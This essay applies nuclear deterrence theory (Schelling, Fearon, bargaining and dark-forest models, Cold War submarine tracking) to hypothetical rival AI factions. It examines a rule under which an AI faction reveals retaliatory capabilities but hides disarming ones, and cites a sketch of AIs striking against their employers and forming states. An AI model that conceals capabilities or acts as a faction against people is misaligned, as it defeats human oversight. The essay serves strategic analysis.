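# Survivable retaliation versus counterforce: which capabilities an AI should reveal

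## What would rival AIs have to reveal or hide?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons, and strategists had to work out which weapons made war more or less likely. Their work suggests that a country should show its enemy it can retaliate after an attack, because the enemy then has little to gain from attacking. It also suggests that the country should not reveal an ability to destroy the enemy's weapons before they are fired, because an enemy who learns of this ability has a reason to fire first.

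An AI system, or a group of them acting together, could one day face the same choice with rival AIs. Nobody has observed AI systems forming opposed camps and deterring one another, so the evidence has to be indirect. It comes from strategic theory, Cold War history, conflict between states in cyberspace, wargames, and tests of current AI systems.

### Terms from nuclear strategy

A *first strike* is an attack made before the rival has attacked, usually to destroy its means of fighting back. A surprise Soviet attack on American missile silos would have been a first strike. A *second strike* is retaliation by a side that has already been attacked, such as American submarines firing after the silos had been destroyed. It requires *survivable* weapons, which are weapons that would still work after the rival's best attack. Missile submarines are the usual example because they are hard to find.

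A *counterforce* capability, or disarming capability, is one that can find, disable or destroy the rival's means of retaliation. It need not be a weapon in the ordinary sense. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, 2017) describes the United States' success in tracking Soviet missile submarines during the 1960s. A navy that knows where the submarines are can attack them in a war, so they are less survivable than their owners suppose. Survivability therefore depends on what the rival can find and reach.

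*Pre-emption* is attacking because one expects to be attacked very soon, as when a government launches its missiles believing the enemy is about to launch. A *preventive attack* is made because the rival is likely to become too strong later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. Israel was trying to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, not to pre-empt an imminent nuclear attack.

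### Factions and their arsenals

From here on, an *AI faction* means one AI system, or several acting together, with its own goals and the means to pursue them against a rival. Goldstein writes that an AI side in a war could be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical and less powerful agents, or a union, corporation or government of AIs that differ from one another. He also sketches how isolated AIs might develop into something like a state, starting with strikes against the companies that employ them and moving on to pooled research, voting procedures, and protection schemes with an AI police force. He thinks the form matters less than the structure of the game the parties are playing. That seems right for the basic logic of deterrence, though a loose union would presumably find it harder than a single agent to keep a secret or carry out a threat.

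What would such a faction have in place of missiles? Four things are the obvious candidates:

- computing capacity, meaning the chips and data centres on which the faction runs;
- stored copies of its own software, from which it could start again;
- access to networks, including any foothold inside the rival's systems;
- control of services or machines, such as a payment system, a power grid or a fleet of robots.

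Stored copies look like the closest match to the submarine. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025), points out that to eliminate a rival AI permanently, an AI would have to destroy every running instance, every backup and anything that could regenerate them. The essay is speculative, but this point follows largely from how software works. A surviving copy keeps the faction in existence, but the faction also needs hardware to run on and a way to hurt the attacker before it has a second strike.

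Goldstein suggests that AI systems may care little for territory and could instead fight over access to crucial information or control over large parts of the internet.

### Why a faction would reveal anything

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack on it. The Soviet ambassador tells the Americans about the machine only after a rogue American general has ordered an attack. Dr. Strangelove replies that the whole point of such a device is lost if it is kept secret. Green and Long describe the machine as militarily effective, because it guaranteed retaliation, but politically ineffective, because nobody knew about it. A deterrent works by influencing a rival's decision, so the rival has to know it exists.

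The *bargaining model of war* also provides a more general case for openness. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the fact that war is costly and both sides know this beforehand. He asked why they don't agree in advance on a settlement that both would prefer to a risky fight.

In the simplest version of the model, A and B dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes the pot, but the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of it. A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Any division that gives A at least *p*(1 − *d*) and at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would. The difference between those two limits is *d*, the amount the two sides save by not fighting and can divide between them.

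With even odds and a war that destroys 20 per cent of the pot, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent. If A's chance of winning is only 30 per cent, A expects 0.24 and B expects 0.56. Both can still do better than war, but the acceptable deals now give A between 24 and 44 per cent.

One reason rational opponents go to war is that they disagree about who would win. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the pot, and that A puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent while B puts A's chance at 40 per cent. A will refuse anything below 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot, and B will refuse anything below 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Those demands add up to 1.04, so no division of the pot can meet both. With these costs of war, no deal is possible once A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than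 25 percentage points.

Telling the other side the truth may not convince it. Fearon argues that each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it, because looking stronger gets it a better deal. The rival knows this and discounts what it hears.

The other answer is a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to war may exist, but if one side would later have a reason to break it and no authority can enforce it, the other has little reason to trust that side's promise. Fearon traces preventive war to this inability to commit, rather than to the growth of a rival's power itself. He also accepts that some disputes might be over things that can't be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing because the parties can usually add side payments or take turns.

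These two causes of war have different implications for what a faction should reveal. Evidence of strength can correct a rival's overconfidence and so make a deal possible, but it does not make the faction's promises more trustworthy. Evidence that the faction can disarm its rival could make them less so, because a rival that learns it can be disarmed next month has little use for an agreement signed today.

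### Goldstein's application to AI

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a war between AI and humanity, not between AIs. He considers only AIs that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. The last condition matters because much weaker AIs would pose little risk and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. For two AI factions, the equivalent condition is that neither is overwhelmingly stronger than the other. Deterrence also requires this, since a faction that cannot hurt its rival has no retaliatory capability to reveal.

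Within those limits, he thinks war is a serious danger because both of the model's causes of war seem unusually strong. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody knows how to turn a score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI performance) into a chance of winning a war, and there is no record of earlier wars to consult. AI systems acquire their strategies in training, so outsiders have little insight into how they would fight, and they can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. Commitment is also a problem, because it is hard to make a lasting bargain with a party whose capabilities may jump suddenly. He adds that a war may be hard to keep limited. Human enemies have often respected recognisable boundaries, such as sparing civilians or not using nuclear weapons, partly because each side could answer a breach in kind, but AIs may have no civilians or cities for an enemy to spare.

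Only some of this applies to conflict between AIs, because part of it depends on differences between humans and machines. Biological weapons do not damage silicon, humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and many people will refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but docile. Two AI factions built in similar ways would have less trouble on these points, and they might find boundaries to respect in each other's data centres or stored copies. Their capabilities would still be hard to measure and could still jump suddenly, and they would still have no track record to judge by. Goldstein's argument is conceptual and does not estimate the probability of war, but his remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, especially those that matter in a conflict. A faction that wanted to avoid a war through misjudgement would have the same reason to let its rival measure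 its capabilities.

### The case for showing nothing

The "dark forest" argument leads to the opposite advice. It is named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, in which civilisations keep silent across interstellar space. The argument assumes that survival matters most, that nobody can verify a stranger's intentions, and that a harmless neighbour may become deadly before there is time to check. It supposedly follows that a civilisation should hide, and destroy any others it finds. The investor Albert Wenger applied the argument to superintelligent AIs in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), on his blog Continuations. He argues that an AI that revealed itself could expect other AIs to attack it, so it would keep its use of resources low enough to escape notice. Wenger also hopes that a kind of mutually assured destruction will hold AIs in check. The two ideas are hard to reconcile, because the threat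 of mutual destruction restrains only opponents who know about it.

The advice to hide also rests on weaker assumptions than the advice to strike. *Dark Forest Theory* (Changkun Ou, 2026) restates the argument as a formal model with computer-checked proofs. In the model, hiding follows from three weak assumptions: some hostile parties exist, revealing oneself makes detection more likely, and extinction is bad enough to outweigh the gains from contact. For striking, suppose that two parties have found each other, that any strike destroys its target with probability *q*, and that a failed strike brings a return strike with the same chance of success. A party that waits dies with probability *rq*, where *r* is the chance that the other side strikes. A party that strikes first dies only if its own attack fails and the reply succeeds, which has probability (1 − *q*)*q*. Leaving aside the resources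 the strike itself uses, attacking is better only when *r* is greater than 1 − *q*. The chance of being attacked must therefore exceed 10 per cent if strikes work nine times in ten, and 70 per cent if they work three times in ten.

That result matters for rivals who already know of each other, because silence can no longer protect them. For them, the rest of the dark-forest argument depends on how likely a strike is to succeed, and survivable forces make success unlikely.

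Bystanders further weaken the case for striking. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) covers agents of any kind, including autonomous agents on open networks, and finds that ten of sixteen earlier treatments assumed that everyone involved was known. If some parties are unknown, one of them may punish the attacker, help the victim or carry out the strike in the attacker's place. In one of Dam's examples, an agent faces an aggressor certain to keep attacking. Even then, over a short horizon, striking is sure to be the better bet only if the agent puts the chance of an unseen party acting at about 45 per cent or less. Over two hundred steps, that threshold falls to about 4 per cent. Dam notes that a case for restraint has the same flaw if it ignores unseen parties, so this result is not an argument for restraint.

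### The rule

Rivals that know of each other must still choose which capabilities to show. The rule examined here is that an AI faction should reveal its ability to retaliate after a first strike, but not its ability to disarm a rival. The reasoning owes much to Thomas Schelling's work on how the fear of surprise attack can reinforce itself.

The rule resembles a policy that Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced in 2016 and that Green and Long quote: the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". But Work wanted to conceal some weapons so that they would still be available if deterrence failed. Under the rule, a faction conceals its disarming capabilities because of what the rival might do if it learned of them. That reason is a claim about the rival's incentives, and it could be wrong even where Work's reason is right.

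Does showing a rival the ability to retaliate actually calm it, and does showing it the ability to disarm it actually provoke it? And can a faction sort its capabilities by this rule, when the same foothold in a rival's network might be used either to punish the rival for attacking or to stop it from retaliating?

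## Why would showing retaliation calm a rival and showing a disarming weapon alarm it?

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is the Old West revolver, the "equalizer", which let either of two men kill the other. Whoever fired first would probably live, so each man had a reason to draw early and to fear that the other would. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain anything by drawing first, and neither would have much reason to suspect the other of planning to.

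Schelling applied this to American and Soviet nuclear forces. Each country could destroy the other, but he cared about whether each could still do so after being attacked. Equal arsenals are unstable if whichever side strikes first can destroy the other's, while unequal arsenals can be stable if neither side can do this. By his reasoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

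### The surprise-attack game

Schelling first published the formal analysis in 1958 in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank. It opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether such fears could lead two rational players to fight even though both prefer peace.

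In Schelling's game, each side chooses whether to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A side that attacks while the other waits gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. As long as *h* is below 1, both sides like peace best. Schelling then supposed that each side might attack even when it should not, with a probability *P* that both sides know. He left open whether it would do so out of irrationality, by accident, or because it actually preferred a successful surprise attack to peace.

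Suppose the other side will attack with probability *P*. Waiting brings 1 if it holds back and −*h* if it doesn't, so waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* on average. Attacking brings *h* if the other side was going to hold back and 0 if both attack, which is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better when

1 − *P* − *Ph* > *h* − *Ph*.

The *Ph* terms cancel, which leaves *P* < 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.5, a side should wait if it thinks the risk of attack is below 50 per cent. With *h* at 0.9, where a successful surprise attack is nearly as good as peace, it should wait only if it thinks the risk is below 10 per cent.

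The two sides' fears did not feed on each other in Schelling's game, although he had expected them to. Suppose *h* = 0.5 and each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. Because 20 per cent is below the limit of 50 per cent, both sides wait, and each knows that the other will reason the same way. The risk of a mistaken attack lowers the value of the game from 1 to 0.64 for each side, but fear does not add to that risk. If one side's probability passes the limit, the other attacks to protect itself, and the first side expects this and attacks too. The chance of war therefore either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn.

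He recovered the gradual spiral by giving each side an imperfect warning system. Radar operators who want to miss fewer bombers have to accept more false alarms, such as mistaking a seagull for a plane. A side that grows more afraid makes its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. The rival sees the added danger and adjusts its own system. At a press conference in April 1958, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how such a process could end. Soviet and American bombers, sent up because of false radar signals, would meet over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that the other had attacked.

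The spiral can level off. Suppose that each percentage point of risk added by one side leads the other to add half a point. An event that raises A's risk of attacking by 3 points then raises R's by 1.5, which adds another 0.75 to A's, and so on until A's risk has risen by 4 points in total and R's by 2. If each side instead added more than a point for every point the other added, the risks would keep rising. Schelling's condition for levelling off is that the product of the two sides' responses, measured in points added per point of the other's increase, is less than 1.

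Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this second model to the Keynesian economics that Schelling had studied in the 1940s, in which a change in spending feeds back through the whole economy. Wilson also points out that Schelling had to give up foresight to get this model, since each side takes the other's current settings as fixed and adjusts to them without working out what the other will do next. Fear builds gradually between parties that react to each other in this way, but if they calculate, it has no effect until it passes a limit. Schelling thought a group that votes might also show the gradual pattern, because members tolerate different amounts of danger and each increase would swing more votes towards attack. A union of AIs that decided by vote would be such a group.

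### What each disclosure changes

In a footnote to the game, Schelling allowed for a surprise attack to fail. He added a probability *Q* that it succeeds and counted a failed surprise as a simultaneous attack, worth 0. If *Q* is the same for both sides, the limit becomes *P* < 1 − *Qh*, so peace can survive more suspicion when a surprise attack is less likely to succeed.

The two sides' chances may differ. For a rival R facing an AI faction A, let *Q_R* be the chance that R's surprise attack on A succeeds and *Q_A* the chance that A's attack on R does. Let *P_A* be R's estimate of the chance that A will attack. Schelling's general formula then implies that R does better to wait when

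*(1 − P_A)(1 − Q_R h) > P_A Q_A h*.

The left side is R's expected loss from attacking when A would have kept the peace, and the right side is R's expected loss from waiting when A was going to attack. The difference between them is R's margin for waiting.

When A shows that its forces are survivable, it lowers *Q_R* and makes the left side bigger. In an extreme case Schelling worked out, with *h* at 0.5 and a 60 per cent chance that the other side attacks, a player who can achieve surprise should strike, but one who can't should wait. When A shows a disarming capability, it raises *Q_A* and makes the right side bigger.

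The table gives a constructed example with *h* = 0.9. The numbers are there to show the mechanism and are not estimates of anything.

| Situation | Q_R | Q_A | P_A | R's margin for waiting | R waits if P_A is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.160 | 46% |
| A shows survivable forces | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.412 | 60% |
| A shows a disarming weapon instead | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.052 | 34% |
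| R also becomes more suspicious | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.084 | 34% |

At the starting point, the left side is 0.7 × 0.46 = 0.322 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.162, so R waits with a margin of 0.160. Survivable forces more than double that margin. The disarming weapon cuts it by about two thirds, but R still waits. R strikes only if its estimate of the chance that A will attack also rises from 30 to 40 per cent. Whether a capability provokes an attack depends on both what it can do and what intentions the rival infers. If R were certain that A would never attack, the right side would be zero and A's weapon would make no difference to R's choice.

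R has good reason to become suspicious, however. Once A can disarm R for certain, A loses only 0.1 by attacking a peaceful R, because it values peace at 1 and victory at 0.9. The same formula, applied to A, implies that A should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack by R is above about 16 per cent, down from 46 per cent before it had the weapon. R can make the same calculation, so it can be alarmed without thinking A is irrational or malicious.

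Survivable forces reassure R on this point too, because a faction that expects to survive an attack has less reason to rush into one. If A showed both its survivable forces and its disarming weapon, R's margin would be +0.304, which is better than at the start. In this example, the disarming weapon does the most harm when its owner's forces are easy to destroy.

In Schelling's payoffs, an attacker whose strike fails loses no more than the value of peace, although nuclear retaliation would do far more damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula that allows for this. If a first strike takes resources *I* to mount, succeeds with probability π, and brings losses of *D* when it fails, the prize for success must be worth at least (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π to justify it. With *I* left out and *D* set at 100, the prize must be worth about 11 if the strike works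 nine times in ten, and 400 if it works one time in five. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation does not restrain the race to build artificial general intelligence in this way, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not hit back. If that is right, the loser has no retaliatory power to show and the rule does not apply.

### Strike-back and strike-first weapons

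Schelling sorted weapons by whether their owner would lose anything by waiting. His "pure" strike-back weapon is an inaccurate missile with an extremely dirty bomb. It could kill most of a country's people but could not hit a well-hidden missile force, and the enemy could not destroy it before launch. Its owner would gain nothing by firing it first. Schelling accepted that, by this reasoning, the weapons most worth protecting are the ones that kill the most people. He compared the arrangement to an exchange of hostages between parties who cannot trust each other's promises.

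At the opposite extreme he put two kinds of weapon. One is so exposed that it could not survive to strike second, so its owner has to use it early or lose it. The other is so specialised for finding and destroying the enemy's forces before launch that it would lose most of its value once the enemy had fired. Owning either, he wrote, is a "tacit declaration" that one expects to strike first. The exposed weapon has this effect even if it cannot disarm anybody, so a faction could alarm its rival by revealing its own vulnerability.

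Schelling acknowledged that most weapons fall in between. They can survive an attack and retaliate, but they could also do serious damage to the enemy's forces in a first strike. Banning every weapon with some first-strike value might leave too little to retaliate with. Many digital capabilities are probably mixed in the same way.

In 1960 the missile submarine came closest to his ideal, and he thought the United States should perhaps want Soviet submarines to be as hard to find as its own, because a Soviet government that feared for its forces would be quicker to fire them. The US Navy still had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one first, but he suggested that Americans might hope the search would fail.

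Survivability also depends on the number of missiles a country has, and Schelling's argument on this point conflicts with the usual case for disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter the attacker, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one of the country's missiles.

- If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker must destroy just over half of them, which takes a little over 200 missiles.
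- If it has 400, the attacker must destroy more than three quarters. That means aiming at least two missiles at each target, or more than 800 in all.
- If it has 800, the attacker must destroy more than seven eighths, which takes over three missiles per target, or more than 2,400.

So two sides with 200 missiles each are barely safe from each other. With 800 each they are very safe, because an all-out attack by one would still leave the other with about 400. Larger forces also make it harder to cheat on an arms agreement. If both sides were supposed to have 200, one that hid some extra missiles might gain the upper hand, but at 800 it would have to hide well over a thousand to do so.

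Schelling warned that the calculation was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. It assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, cannot check which targets it has already hit, and must hit each missile separately. If one attack could disable the whole force, as it might with many copies of a program that share a flaw, adding more of the same would not help.

### Giving up the ability to surprise

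Schelling advised weakening a disarming capability where the rival can see, whereas under the rule a faction keeps quiet about it. In his game, A's ability to surprise R can hurt A, because R may attack out of fear of it. If A can't persuade R that its intentions are peaceful, it should visibly reduce that ability, or even pay to improve R's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the vault they share. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can't do business without it. In the last row of the table, A would have to lower its chance of success from certainty to below about 77 per cent before R would prefer to wait.

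Keeping a weapon secret doesn't lower R's estimate of *Q_A*, and R acts on that estimate even when it rests only on suspicion. Blunting the weapon can lower the estimate, but it makes the weapon less useful to A, and R has to be able to see that it has happened. This is why Schelling looked to changes in the forces themselves. An agreement to react more slowly to a radar signal would be hard to enforce, because neither side can observe how long the other would wait to be sure.

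### If the payoffs are uncertain

Schelling's players know each other's payoffs and each other's *P*. That knowledge stops the spiral in his first model, since each side can see that the other has no good reason to attack. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops this assumption. In its game, two governments decide whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows only its own reasons for wanting them. Nearly all types of government prefer that neither side arm, but a tiny fraction would arm whatever the other did. Slightly less aggressive types arm as a precaution against that fraction, and the added danger leads others to arm too. If the governments are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare the types that would always arm.

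Baliga and Sjöström found that when aggressive types are rare enough, exchanging non-binding messages can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. They add that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system and does not help when striking first brings a large advantage. So a faction with a known disarming weapon could not expect to calm its rival with assurances alone.

*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) offers a later bargaining model that narrows the conditions for a spiral. One side's aggression makes the other more aggressive if the sides lose little from conflict and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other more likely to hold back.

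Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) studied surprise attack in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. They separate a predatory motive, which is what a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, from a pre-emptive motive, which is what it saves by attacking an opponent who is also attacking. Peace is possible when both sides know the payoffs and the predatory motive is weak enough, but if they see the value of peace even slightly differently, the pre-emptive motive also matters.

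With Schelling's payoffs, and 1 as the value of lasting peace, their condition for peace reduces to (*Q_R* + *Q_A*)*h* < 1. The constructed example starts at 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so it fails this condition even if neither side would ever attack irrationally. Survivable forces lower the figure to 0.72, while the disarming weapon raises it to 1.44. A little uncertainty therefore makes both halves of the rule matter more than they do in Schelling's game.

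Their results also support his claim about equality. A stronger side has little to fear from a weaker one, and the weaker side gains little by pre-empting, so inequality can help keep the peace if the weaker side can still seriously harm an attacker. More weapons do not always help, because they make attacking less attractive but also make it worse to be the victim. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that extremely destructive weapons will typically deter, whereas weapons such as semi-automatic guns may make conflict more likely.

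People can also strike out of fear even when they know the payoffs and would gain no money by striking. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds, during which they could ruin each other. They found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it, and up to 80 per cent struck because of that fear.

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) also let players buy "rockets". A player with more rockets could safely ruin the other, but a strike between equals ruined both. One player gained a lead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and 13 of those 17 ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. There were no strikes in the 12 pairs that stayed level. Equality kept the peace here because an attacker was certain to be ruined too. When one player began with an extra half rocket, so that the two could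 never be level, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. In four of those, the player who started behind overtook the other and struck.

In another version, the players could not see each other's rockets, and strikes occurred in only 3 of 29 pairs. The same rockets served for protection and for attack, so hiding them left a would-be attacker unsure whether a strike would lead to its own destruction. This result supports secrecy about a mixed capability, which seems to conflict with a rule that recommends showing retaliatory strength. However, the experiment did not test showing a purely retaliatory force while hiding a separate disarming one.

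Schelling also took *P* as given, though much of the danger may come from *P* itself. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), the historian Francis J. Gavin argues that accidents and surprise attacks driven by military technology have rarely been the main causes of modern wars. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor after American demands that both governments knew made war very likely, and most historians now trace the First World War to deliberate political choices. If Gavin is right, how a rival interprets a faction's aims will usually matter more than the faction's exact chance of disarming it.

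### If there are more than two players

Schelling illustrates a larger game with two armed watchmen in the same dark building. Both would be safer if they agreed to be slower to shoot, but the chance of meeting a real burglar limits how long they can wait. He credits the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns with a worse possibility, in which a third party that wants the other two to fight stages an attack that neither can trace. Unlike Dam's unseen parties, which might restrain an attacker by punishing it, this third party could start the war.

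A third faction also makes survivability harder to prove, because forces that would survive an attack by R alone might not survive one by R and an ally.

### If the rival doubts the threat

A faction may prove that its forces would survive an attack and still leave its rival unsure whether it would use them. In the table row where R has only a 20 per cent chance of destroying A's forces, R might think that A would use the survivors only half the time. If an unanswered attack counts as a success, R's chance of success is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is the same figure A started with, so showing its forces has gained A nothing.

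Schelling saw that when neither side can disarm the other, a country that retaliates invites a further attack it cannot prevent, so it may prefer not to retaliate. Its threat to do so is most doubtful for lesser provocations, such as an attack on an ally. He proposed limited retaliation as an answer. If both forces are secure, neither side has much reason to mistake a small punitive strike for the start of a disarming attack, so a threat of limited retaliation is easier to believe than a threat of mutual destruction. He conceded that such an exchange might not stay limited. A faction relying on limited retaliation would have to show that it could carry out a small strike as well as a devastating one.

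## What does a capability lose when a rival learns of it?

Schelling sorted weapons by what they could do to an enemy's forces and by whether their owner could safely wait. A faction deciding what to reveal must also ask whether a capability would still work once a rival knew about it. A tank is just as dangerous to an army that has read its specifications, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw fails once the missiles' owner repairs the flaw.

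Green and Long call a capability clandestine if it may not work at all once an adversary knows about it. One of their examples is an alleged American effort to stop North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. Such a capability deters nobody while it stays secret. If its owner merely announces that it can disable a rival's missiles, the rival probably won't believe the claim, but a demonstration may show the rival what to repair. Scholars of cyber conflict call this dilemma the cyber commitment problem.

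Secrecy matters for both retaliatory and disarming capabilities. The owner of a clandestine disarming capability has two reasons to hide it, since the rule recommends hiding it and revealing it may make it ineffective. A clandestine means of retaliation is harder to decide about, because the rule recommends revealing it even though doing so may make it ineffective.

### When is a secret worth giving up?

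Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to signal clandestine capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argued that in a long peacetime competition, the choice between concealing and revealing a capability depends on two variables. One is how easily the owner could replace the capability or do the same job another way. The other is how readily the adversary could counter it, which depends on the cost of a countermeasure and whether the adversary's organisations would adopt one.

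Let *V* be the capability's value in a war, *S* the value of the best substitute, and *c* the chance that the rival counters the capability after learning of it. The expected loss from disclosure is then *c*(*V* − *S*), and disclosure makes sense only if the political gain is larger. The table gives a constructed example with *V* set at 100.

| | Rival can easily counter it (c = 0.9) | Rival would struggle to counter it (c = 0.2) |
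|---|---|---|
| No substitute (S = 0) | Cost 90: conceal | Cost 20: reveal only for a sizeable gain |
| Good substitute (S = 80) | Cost 18: reveal only for a sizeable gain | Cost 4: reveal readily |

The gain may also be brief, since a capability that the rival has countered no longer deters it.

CANOPY WING belongs in the top left of the table. According to East German intelligence sources, it was an American electronic-warfare programme of the early 1980s that could interfere with the Soviet Union's control of its forces, including its nuclear forces. Green and Long think the United States kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, which they may have done anyway in the mid-1980s. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by the two, describes what sounds like the same weakness, which would have let the United States stop the Soviet high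 command's orders from reaching its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. Such a capability is plainly disarming, so the rule would also have kept it hidden.

The case at the bottom right of the table began in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and killed all 269 people on board. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that the Soviet government was lying about the attack. The release revealed to the Soviets that Americans had been listening. But the intercepts were far from the only source of intelligence, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive. Green and Long add that the Soviet Air Defence Forces were slow to change and powerful enough to resist an overhaul. An AI faction that could rewrite its own software might respond much faster, which would move more of its rival's capabilities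 into the left-hand column.

Stealth aircraft suggest a way to avoid the choice, at least for a while. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its aircraft could evade radar but misled them about how. French intelligence had obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of what the KGB was collecting on Western technology, and the Americans allegedly used it to decide what false information to supply. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft, although it thought the Soviets' knowledge had helped them anticipate the threat and perhaps focus their research.

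This is weaker evidence for deterrence than for secrecy. The CIA's finding is about countermeasures and does not show that stealth made Soviet leaders more cautious. Part of the account also comes from one of the deception's chief architects. If a faction used the same trick, its rival might believe less of what it said later.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Sound travels more slowly as the sea gets colder with depth, then faster again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the depth where they travel slowest, so they can stay in a channel there and carry for hundreds of miles. The US Navy exploited this with networks of underwater microphones called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). SOSUS gave only a rough position for a Soviet submarine, so aircraft and quiet attack submarines then searched the area. An attack submarine could follow the Soviet boat from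 behind, sometimes for its entire patrol.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* explains that geography helped the Americans track Soviet submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so boats based in the western Soviet Union had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States, and the Americans knew to wait for them there. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing.

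The Navy tried to hide how well the tracking worked, because Soviet engineers could make their submarines quieter if they learned how far the noise carried. Forces following up a SOSUS contact used only passive sonar, which listens without sending a pulse that the target could hear.

Soviet publications suggest that the secret held for a time. *Soviet Perceptions of U.S. Antisubmarine Warfare Capabilities* (Herrick, Lembo and Hainline, 1980) collects statements from the early and mid-1960s by Soviet writers describing nuclear submarines as extremely hard to find. One wrote in 1966 of their "virtual invulnerability". Soviet admirals may have been less confident of this in private, and a writer in 1965 called submarines that hunt other submarines a formidable new enemy.

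The United States kept its intention to attack Soviet missile submarines less secret than its means of doing so. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) reviews American officials' public statements on the subject. Before 1965, officials said openly that they would attack these submarines in a war. Official policy then moved towards mutual assured destruction, but officials kept hinting at such attacks. In 1977, an American admiral called all enemy submarines "fair game" in a conventional war.

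The Carter administration's arms-control statement for fiscal year 1980 declared a policy of not developing a capability against missile submarines. The next year's statement ruled out only a disarming first strike, and the 1983 edition, under Ronald Reagan, contained no such denial. In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, wrote that American forces would destroy Soviet missile submarines even in a non-nuclear war, to shift the nuclear balance. Perse concluded that this would not have surprised the Soviets, but he was inferring their views from American statements.

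The Soviets also had a spy in the US Navy, John Walker, a communications specialist who sold them secrets from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985, with help from members of his family. *The War Beneath the Seas* (1985), a press article published soon after the arrest, suggested that the ring's most damaging leaks could be about antisubmarine warfare. Green and Long write that a spy ring revealed the tracking, that the Soviets responded as the Americans had feared, and that the United States needed years to recover even part of what it had lost.

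Soviet submarines did become quieter, beginning with an attack submarine NATO called the Victor III. New Delta-class missile submarines could hit the United States from waters near their own ports, so they no longer had to pass the American barriers. Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines protected them in these waters, which Western analysts called bastions. The bastions were too shallow for sound to carry through the deep channel. Later boats could also hide under the Arctic ice.

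Espionage cannot explain all of this. Longer-range missiles were worth having anyway, and Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that staying close to home suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defence. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, says the technological gap narrowed because of Soviet innovations as well as technology acquired from the West.

The Americans did keep some of the ability. They towed long lines of microphones behind ships near the bastions and could still follow submarines they detected leaving port. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, as saying that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number. He was confident it could do serious harm to the missile submarines at very short notice.

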